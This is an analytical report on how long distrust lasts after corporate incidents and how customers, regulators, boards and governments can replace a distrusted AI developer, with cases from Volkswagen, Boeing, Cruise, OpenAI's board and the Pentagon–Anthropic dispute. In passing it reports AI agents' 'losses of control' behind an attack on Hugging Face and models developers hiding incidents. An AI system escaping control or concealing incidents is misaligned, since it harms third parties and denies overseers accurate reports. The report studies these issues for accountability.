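Even without a pandemic, a share price is a poor measure of how long distrust lasts, because investors try to price in all the future damage on the day they hear the news. Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million a year indefinitely and investors discount future earnings at 10 per cent a year, which makes the company worth $1 billion. Its value falls by about $50 million, or 5 per cent, whether distrust reduces earnings by $20 million a year for three years or by $5 million a year forever. The fall in the share price alone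 therefore can't show whether investors expect the distrust to last three years or forever.

Share prices better show which events investors expect to be expensive. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that crashes measurably cut an airline's value, by an average of about $4.5 million, which was small compared with the total harm to society. Krieger and Chen (2015), in *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, found that aircraft makers' shares fall by almost 0.5 per cent after a typical accident, but that the reaction differs greatly depending on whether the maker might be to blame. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, put the average loss at $21.3 million for fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and concluded that lawsuits and regulation could not account for all of it.

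Financial fraud destroys far more value. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38 per cent of their market value when news of the misconduct came out.

Part of that loss only corrects an inflated share price. In Karpoff and colleagues' example, a company worth $150 overstates its assets and investors value it at $165. When the truth comes out, the price should fall by $15 even if nobody trusts the company any less. They estimated this correction from the assets each company later wrote off, subtracted it from the total loss along with fines and legal settlements, and called the rest lost reputation. For every dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar, another $0.36 in legal penalties, and $2.71 in reputation.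 Reputation made up about two-thirds of the total loss and legal penalties less than a tenth.

The reputation figure is what remains after the subtractions, so it includes more than distrust, such as the cost of new controls and the months managers spend answering investigators' questions instead of running the business. The figure could also be too low, since 190 of the 384 companies with full data failed or left the stock exchange before the proceedings ended, and the researchers could no longer observe their share prices. Many of those companies had no recovery to measure, though some may have falsified their accounts because they were already failing.

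In pollution cases, by contrast, little or none of the fall in a company's share price seems to come from damage to its reputation. Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of a study by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when violations were first reported. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly concluded that fines and other legal costs were about large enough to account for the losses.

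Pollution mostly harms people who live near a factory and may never buy anything from its owner, while accounting fraud harms investors and lenders, whose money the company will need again. OpenAI's July attack looks more like pollution than fraud, because it harmed Hugging Face and left OpenAI's own customers unaffected. If the comparison holds, customers will impose little of the penalty for such an accident, and courts and regulators will have to impose the rest.

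### Volkswagen and its German rivals

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that made them run more cleanly during official emissions tests than on the road. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, studied how this affected other German carmakers, which US authorities had not accused. They compared how sales of German and non-German makes changed after the scandal, and used buyers' choices to estimate how much they valued each car. The scandal reduced the value buyers placed on the other German makers' cars by an average of $2,057 and cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6 per cent.

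That second figure is the estimated effect of the damaged reputation alone. A German rival's actual sales could fall by less, since some people who no longer wanted a Volkswagen would buy a BMW. Non-German makers also gained some of Volkswagen's lost customers, so simply comparing their sales with those of German rivals can exaggerate the gap. This is a reason to estimate demand as well.

Volkswagen's deception spread distrust to its competitors, whereas Boeing's accidents apparently did not. The faulty flight-control software was on one Boeing model, so it gave passengers no reason to distrust Airbus. A car buyer in 2015 had more reason to wonder whether other German makers had cheated in the same tests, since they sold similar engines under the same rules. AI developers are closer to the carmakers in this respect because they train similar systems in similar ways, and several of them admitted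 similar accidents within weeks of OpenAI's admission.

Volkswagen itself seems to have recovered in public opinion within about eight years. It came last of 100 companies in Harris' reputation ranking of early 2016, but by 2023 it was above Tesla, which ranked 62nd (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk’s Tesla suffers huge hit in closely watched brand reputation poll*). The fraud had cost Volkswagen more than €32 billion by then. Sales recovered far sooner than its reputation, and in 2016, the year after the scandal, the Volkswagen group sold more cars worldwide than any other maker. Most of its customers lived outside the United States, and many of them bought petrol cars, which the scandal hadn't affected.

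### Opinion over decades

American support for building nuclear power stations fell after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Support partly recovered within months, then declined again through the 1980s. But the accident can't explain the whole decline, because support had been falling since the mid-1970s. Utilities were already abandoning projects for financial reasons, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered in the four years before the accident.

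Reactions to the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011 differed greatly between countries. In Japan, support for nuclear power fell from 62 to 39 per cent in a WIN-Gallup International survey taken soon after the accident, although the first figure relies on people's memory of their earlier views. In the United States, Gallup found 57 per cent in favour of nuclear energy a few days before the accident and 57 per cent a year later. American support then dropped to 44 per cent in 2016, when energy was cheap and no new accident had happened, and reached 61 per cent by 2025.

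Japanese opinion on nuclear power took about twelve years to turn after the Fukushima accident. In February 2023, 51 per cent of respondents to a poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun favoured restarting reactors, the first majority since the accident. Germany had responded to Fukushima by closing eight reactors immediately and setting a date for closing the rest. By the time it shut the last three in April 2023, opinion had changed, and 59 per cent of Germans told the broadcaster ARD's pollsters that this was a mistake.

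Both polls were taken after the jump in energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. People may have become more willing to accept nuclear power because they needed electricity, without thinking any better of the companies that run the reactors. Similarly, customers might return to an AI developer they still distrust if its product becomes indispensable.

Public opinion on genetically modified food suggests that distrust can develop without a major accident. The industry has had nothing comparable to a plane crash or a meltdown, but by 2010 European opponents of the food outnumbered supporters by about three to one in Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. In the United States, the share of adults who thought such food was worse for their health rose from 39 per cent in 2016 to 49 per cent in 2018, according to the Pew Research Center.

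One possible cause of the distrust in Europe is an incident in another part of the food industry. The first large shipments of modified soya arrived in 1996, the year the British government admitted that beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably infected people. Officials who had vouched for beef then vouched for soya. Shoppers also gained little from the new crops, which mostly helped farmers. And a company can't repair a product that has no known fault, so regulators can't announce that the problem is over, as they did for the MAX.

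Distrust of AI was also rising before July 2026, over issues such as jobs and data centres. The history of genetically modified food suggests that this distrust could last for many years even if developers had no further accidents.

### Deception, repetition, alternatives and new leaders

| Case | Deception | Repetition | Ease of avoiding the product | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | Not the main issue | Crashes in 1979 and 1989 | Moderate | Grounding in 1979 |
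| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing admitted that employees had misled the regulator | Two crashes, then a blowout | Moderate for passengers, hard for airlines | 20-month grounding, two new chief executives |
| Volkswagen | Yes | One scheme over several years | Easy | Chief executive resigned within a week |
| Accounting fraud | Yes, in most cases | Varied | Easy for new investors | Most of those responsible lost their jobs |
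| Fukushima | Its operator had falsified safety records years before | No second accident | Hard | New regulator in Japan, closures in Germany |
| Modified food | No central case | No major accident | Easy where labels show it | Strict approval and labelling in Europe |

These data come closest to isolating the effect of deception. The studies of fraud and pollution each cover hundreds of companies, use similar methods and separate legal costs from the rest of the loss. Reputational damage accounts for most of the loss in fraud cases and little or none of it in pollution cases. This fits the trust games, in which selfishness did more lasting damage when it followed a lie. But fraud and pollution also harm different people, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to dishonesty. The comparison also covers only the size of the loss, not how long people stayed suspicious.

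The effect of repeated accidents is harder to study because few companies have the same accident twice. Martins, Cró and Moutinho examined share prices around eight incidents with Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024. Boeing's shares fell while those of Airbus and Embraer rose, so investors expected Boeing's competitors to benefit. But with only one company, it is impossible to separate the effect of the eighth incident from the damage done by the earlier ones. Passengers returned to the DC-10 about as quickly after the second crash as after the first.

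Deregulation let American airlines compete for the same passengers, and the only signs of lost demand after crashes come from the period that followed. This is what we would expect if people punish a company only when they can easily switch to another. The evidence is thin, though, because the effect was weak and much else about air travel changed in those years.

The effect of new leadership can't be isolated. In US enforcement cases over false accounts between 1978 and 2003, 93 per cent of the people the authorities identified as responsible lost their jobs, so hardly any companies kept their leaders and could serve as a comparison. According to Axios, most changes of chief executive also come while a company's reputation score is falling sharply. A company whose reputation is at its lowest point will often improve somewhat whoever takes over.

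Boeing has changed chief executives twice since the MAX crashes. Dave Calhoun took over to repair the damage from the crashes, but the company's reputation reached its record low while he was in charge. Kelly Ortberg replaced him in August 2024. In *How Kelly Ortberg is rebuilding Boeing from the inside out*, Tully (2026) credits him with helping to turn the company around after a long slump. The rise in Boeing's reputation score in 2026 could reflect that turnaround, but it could also reflect two years without an incident as memorable as the panel blowout on a Boeing passenger jet over the United States.

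### How AI developers differ

Few companies make the most capable AI models, and even fewer make large airliners. Morning Consult observes that Boeing has more room for error than companies in crowded markets. An airline that leaves Boeing may have to wait years for an Airbus and retrain its pilots, whereas many businesses could switch to another AI model within weeks. AI developers' sales could therefore fall faster than Boeing's did. But AI customers may not find a competitor with a clearly better recent record, as airlines could when they considered leaving Boeing.

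AI products also change too quickly for people to learn to trust them as passengers learned to trust the DC-10. Airlines flew that plane for decades, and each safe flight was evidence about the same design. Regulators could spend 20 months examining the MAX because the plane they cleared would be the one that flew. An AI developer replaces its best model within months, so a clean record with one model is weaker evidence about the next. The developer can truthfully say it has retired the model that caused an accident, but outsiders still have to judge whether the staff and methods behind it have improved. Boeing's rating, which covers the whole company, is probably a better guide to that judgment than bookings on the MAX.

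The biggest difference is that outsiders see less of what goes wrong at an AI developer than at an airline. An airline can't hide a crash, and public investigators examine the wreckage and publish the cause. By contrast, OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control when its public list had 19 entries. A year without reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI developer than for an aircraft maker, and an old incident can come to light just as people are starting to forget the last one. Barnett noted that damaging revelations about the MAX kept appearing for a year while it was grounded, but they concerned crashes that everyone already knew about.

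Regulators had the authority to ground the MAX and the expertise to judge when it was fit to fly again, and Barnett thought it was their approval that would reassure passengers. No agency has equivalent power over AI models being tested inside a company. Some regulators can stop an AI product from operating on public roads, as California did in 2023 when it suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits. But with a general-purpose model, customers have to decide for themselves when the danger has passed, or take the developer's word for it.

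## How a developer can be replaced

Outsiders who have lost trust in a developer can do more than wait for it to improve. They can move their business, a permit or control of the company to someone else. This makes sense only if the replacement is likely to be more careful, and by enough to justify the trouble. As a rule, outsiders should replace a developer when

(belief in the alternative − belief in the incumbent) × loss avoided > cost of switching

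Each belief is the probability that a developer is careful. The loss avoided is the extra harm outsiders expect from an opportunistic developer compared with a careful one.

### When switching pays

Suppose outsiders think the incumbent has a 20% chance of being careful and an alternative developer has a 50% chance. An opportunistic developer would do them 10 units of extra harm, and switching costs the equivalent of 2 units. The expected extra harm is 8 units if they stay and 5 if they switch. Switching reduces the expected harm by 3 units, which is more than it costs, so they should replace the incumbent.

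Now suppose the alternative and other rivals have incidents of their own, and outsiders' belief in the alternative falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Switching now gains only 1.5, so outsiders should keep the incumbent, even though their opinion of it hasn't improved. Switching would be worthwhile only if their belief in the alternative were above 0.4.

The rivals' incidents might also improve outsiders' view of the incumbent, if they suggest that careful developers have accidents more often than the 5 per cent of years assumed earlier. At a rate of 11 per cent, one incident lowers the belief that a developer is careful from 0.5 to 0.35, instead of to 0.2. The higher rate applies to the incumbent and the rival alike, so both stand at 0.35 and there is nothing to gain by switching. The incumbent should stay at 0.2 only if outsiders have other evidence against it, such as signs that it hid an incident.

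The loss of 10 has to cover the whole relationship. With the earlier yearly incident rates of 5 per cent for careful developers and 20 per cent for opportunistic ones, switching from a developer believed to be careful with probability 0.2 to one with probability 0.5 lowers the yearly chance of an incident from 17 to 12.5 per cent. A customer who expects to stay for five years would avoid 0.225 incidents on average. Each incident would therefore have to do about 9 units of damage to justify a switching cost of 2.

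People who apply the rule can reach different answers because they bear different losses. OpenAI's July attack harmed Hugging Face and, by OpenAI's account, none of OpenAI's own customers. A customer who would bear only 1 of the 10 units of loss would gain just 0.3 by switching, and so would stay, but a government that counts all 10 would want the developer replaced.

Better information about an alternative developer can be worth more than switching to it. Suppose the alternative has a 35 per cent chance of being careful, and an outside evaluator could establish for certain whether it is. The customer would switch only if it is, gaining 8 units at a cost of 2. The evaluation is therefore worth up to 0.35 × (8 − 2) = 2.1 units to a customer who would not have switched without it.

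### Punishing a developer or choosing a better one

The rule depends only on which developer is likely to be more careful from now on, not on whether the incumbent deserves to lose the business. Political scientists have argued over the same distinction in elections, where voters can punish past conduct or select a better type of politician.

In John Ferejohn's 1986 model, all politicians are alike and would neglect their duties if they could. Voters set a standard and vote out any incumbent who misses it. This threat makes the incumbent work, and voters lose nothing by carrying it out because the challenger is no better or worse. James Fearon showed in 1999 that this depends on politicians being identical. If they differ even slightly, voters prefer whoever is more likely to be good, and they won't dismiss an incumbent they think is better than the challenger just to carry out a threat.

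The threat of being replaced deters a developer from cutting corners only if customers are likely enough to leave after an incident. Suppose cutting corners saves the developer 1 unit but raises its chance of an incident from 5 to 20 per cent, and being replaced would lose it 20 units of future business. If customers always leave after an incident, cutting corners loses the developer 3 units of business on average, which is more than it saves. If they leave only one time in four, the average loss is 0.75 units, which is less than it saves. In this example, the threat fails once customers leave less than a third of the time.

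Customers who follow the replacement rule will stay with a developer whenever the alternatives look nearly as bad. Their threat to leave is therefore weakest when every leading developer has had incidents, as was the case by September 2026.

### Who can replace what

Outsiders and insiders have at least seven ways to replace a developer or part of one:

| Mechanism | Who can start it | What changes | Speed | Use so far |
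|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leave | Any customer | That customer's supplier | Minutes for a private user, weeks or more for a business | Often, for many reasons |
| A public buyer changes supplier | An agency or its superiors | The supplier to one agency or many | Months | Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 |
| A regulator withdraws a permit or market access | The licensing authority | The right to operate or sell | As little as a day | Cruise, 2023; no known case under the EU's AI Act |
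| A court issues an order | A prosecutor or injured party | Usually a practice | Months to years | California has asked for one against OpenAI |
| Directors remove executives | A majority of the board | The chief executive | A day | OpenAI, 2023, reversed within five days |
| A controlling foundation or trust acts | Its directors or trustees | The company's board | Days, on paper | OpenAI, 2023, through the nonprofit's board |
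| The state takes over | A government, often with a new law | The owners and usually the leaders | Months | No leading AI developer |

Customers may leave for reasons other than distrust. Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono* relays a report that executives at Meta and Microsoft asked employees to use Anthropic's Claude less because it was costing billions of dollars a year and both companies had their own tools.

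Governments usually need a stronger motive than distrust to take over a company. Japan's government took majority control of Tepco, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, in July 2012, 16 months after the meltdowns, and new leaders took charge. It did so largely because Tepco could not pay for the disaster without public money. A rich AI developer would be less likely to need public money after an accident, so a government would have less opportunity to take it over.

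### Cruise and its permits

The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, shows how quickly a regulator can act when the law lets it withdraw a company's permit. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

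Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. According to the department's suspension order, officials saw video of the collision but not of the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. They received the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. The department gave two main reasons, one about competence and one about integrity: the cars were not safe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information.

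Cruise insisted that it had shown officials the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full recording in meetings but had trouble with their internet connection, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that they meant to deceive. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false accident report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. The regulator had taken the cars off the road based on an allegation of dishonesty, a year before the company admitted to any.

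The switch was also cheap. Waymo, a competitor, held permits in the same city and kept running, so passengers could open another app.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other executives the following month. It never got its Californian driverless permits back. In December 2024, nearly 14 months after the suspension, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand. The suspension had contributed to both problems by keeping Cruise off the road while Waymo grew. General Motors might have given up anyway, since it had already spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

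### OpenAI's directors and its employees

OpenAI's directors replaced their chief executive faster than any regulator could have, but the change lasted less than a week. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". The directors had all the legal power they needed to do this, and as board members of the nonprofit that controlled the company, they had a duty to its mission rather than to investors.

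The directors who removed Altman lacked the support of OpenAI's employees. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered to hire them along with Altman. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for him to return. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

In terms of the replacement rule, the directors had misjudged how much they would lose by switching. A new chief executive would have been little use without a staff. If the employees had gone to Microsoft, they would have built the same technology at a company the nonprofit had no power over, so trying to replace the chief executive could have reduced outside control instead of strengthening it.

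Outsiders can learn little from Altman's dismissal about how careful he was, because the board published no evidence. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the decision. According to OpenAI's summary of that review, the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between him and the directors, not because of concerns about product safety. The review also found that the board was entitled to remove him but acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without warning important partners. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders again had to take the company's word for what the review found.

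Altman kept his job, and most of his opponents lost theirs. Future directors may conclude that a board trying again would need to show employees its evidence early and have a successor they would accept. It would be difficult to do this without alerting the person the board wanted to remove.

OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, but its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the directors of the business. When the arrangement began, the two boards had almost the same members, so the foundation's directors could have replaced the business's board only by removing themselves from it.

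Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of the company. Under the design Anthropic described in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company would gain the right to elect a majority of its board. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees also depend on the company for much of their information, and its employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. No public case shows how either body would act after a safety incident.

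### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented attempt to replace an AI developer was a punishment for keeping limits on its product. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

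That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

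On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

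Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to do so. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even for work unrelated to defence.

Changing supplier would have been enough if the Pentagon had only wanted a model without the two limits, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Stopping a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business did not improve the Pentagon's own supply and served only as punishment. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government.

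The measures also affected Anthropic's business outside defence. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. Lin suspended them on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

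The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law applies to Anthropic's conduct regardless of its motives.

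The two courts could reach different outcomes because they were applying different statutes. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the appeals court accepted that the law in the Californian case requires a hostile motive, but found that the law before it does not. The court thought it was enough that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. The dissenting judge thought both laws required a hostile motive.

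The two courts also weighed the same facts differently. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The firm notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to put contractors who use Claude at legal risk.

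Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

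### What the Pentagon meant by trust

In the Californian case, the government's remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it could not "trust" the company to ensure the integrity of its models. It feared that Anthropic would put its own limits ahead of the military's orders. So far in this report, distrusting a developer has meant expecting it to take too little care, but the Pentagon thought Anthropic might take too much.

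The replacement rule works for any quality a buyer cares about, including obedience, so a buyer that wants obedience can follow the rule correctly and still leave everyone else worse off. Suppose the public thinks the supplier that refused is careful with probability 0.5 and its successor with probability 0.2. If a careless supplier causes a loss of 10, the switch raises the public's expected harm by 3 units, which the buyer may ignore.

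The Pentagon's choice of other suppliers suggests that safety incidents mattered little to it. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini. OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack less than six weeks earlier. However, officials had long planned the addition, and the attack involved no product the Pentagon was using.

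The Pentagon was determined to stop using Anthropic's models, but replacing them still took about seven months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was still under way on 11 September. Punto Informatico reports that the six-month deadline slipped by about a month because engineers had to remove Claude from Maven, software from Palantir that the military uses to plan strikes and choose targets. The Pentagon has since confirmed that it no longer uses Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, but it has not named the replacement models.

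Anthropic's refusal is fairly good evidence of restraint on the weapons limit, because the company gave up a large customer and risked much more. If Hegseth was right that no other vendor had raised such concerns, few opportunists would have done the same. But Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development that same week, so it was not holding firm on every promise. The refusal also helped Anthropic commercially, as some private users reportedly moved to Claude from ChatGPT during the dispute, though the company could hardly have counted on enough of them to cover billions in lost sales.

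Other developers may conclude that refusing a government is too dangerous. If they do, outsiders would see fewer acts of restraint by which to judge them. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the Californian court that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

### Europe's power over market access

The European Commission can now restrict an AI model, much as California restricted Cruise's cars. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The limit is the higher of the two, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch),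 so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The European Commission normally starts by asking for documents. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, and in an extreme case restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recall on 11 September when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

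So far the Commission is known to have used only the mildest of these powers, requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Some concerned safety and security. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. cash.ch reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had restricted or recalled a model.

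A recall would also have done little about the July attack, because taking a product off sale in Europe doesn't stop a company from testing an unreleased model in the United States. The power to order a recall works mainly as a threat to the company's income. Using it would force every European customer of the model to switch at once, including those who had built their business on it, and the Commission would probably get the blame. Developers know this, which makes the threat less credible against a popular model than against a minor one.

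### When the rival is less careful

Critics of replacement can cite the Pentagon's decision, which may have sent business to less careful companies. But the same thing can happen when a buyer sincerely wants a careful developer, because outsiders see only the incidents that come to light. Suppose careful developers disclose every incident, while opportunistic ones have four times as many but hide more than three-quarters of them. A careful developer is then more likely to have a visible incident than an opportunistic one, so customers who leave after every disclosed incident would move, on average, towards the opportunistic developers.

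The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch. Her argument is reasonable for any single product, but as a general policy it punishes candour, which also gives developers a reason to keep their doubts about a model to themselves.

A developer that expects to lose its customers whatever it does has no reason to protect its reputation, like the store in the last round of Kreps and Wilson's model. It may cut corners to earn what it can before they leave. Outsiders who threaten to replace a developer therefore need to give it a reason to behave well, such as a date on which they will reconsider.

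The main argument for replacing a developer even at a loss is that the threat of replacement won't deter developers if customers never carry it out. In the earlier example, customers who kept an incumbent because the alternative had fallen to 0.35 acted in their own interests, since switching would have left them 0.5 units worse off. But if every customer reasons this way, developers can cut corners without being replaced. Accepting the small loss once could be worthwhile if it made all developers more careful afterwards. An individual customer has little reason to accept it, because most of the benefit goes to others, but a large public buyer or a regulator has more reason because it deals with the same few companies for years.

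Outsiders can avoid much of this conflict by making it easier to switch. If the cost of switching in the example falls from 2 to 1, the gain of 1.5 exceeds it, and customers can carry out the threat without hurting themselves. A business could keep a second model tested and ready, and avoid building one supplier's product so deeply into its systems that removing it takes months. New work doesn't require moving anything, so a customer can leave its existing systems alone and give its next contract to whichever developer looks more careful, even if the difference is small.

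Easier switching would also have helped the Pentagon drop Anthropic. Buyers could make their motives easier to judge by publishing in advance what would make them leave, such as a developer hiding an incident or skipping a promised test. Developers would then know what to avoid, and others could see whether the buyer applied its standard to every developer. The Pentagon had no such standard for Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance, and it had bought Claude for two years with those limits in place.
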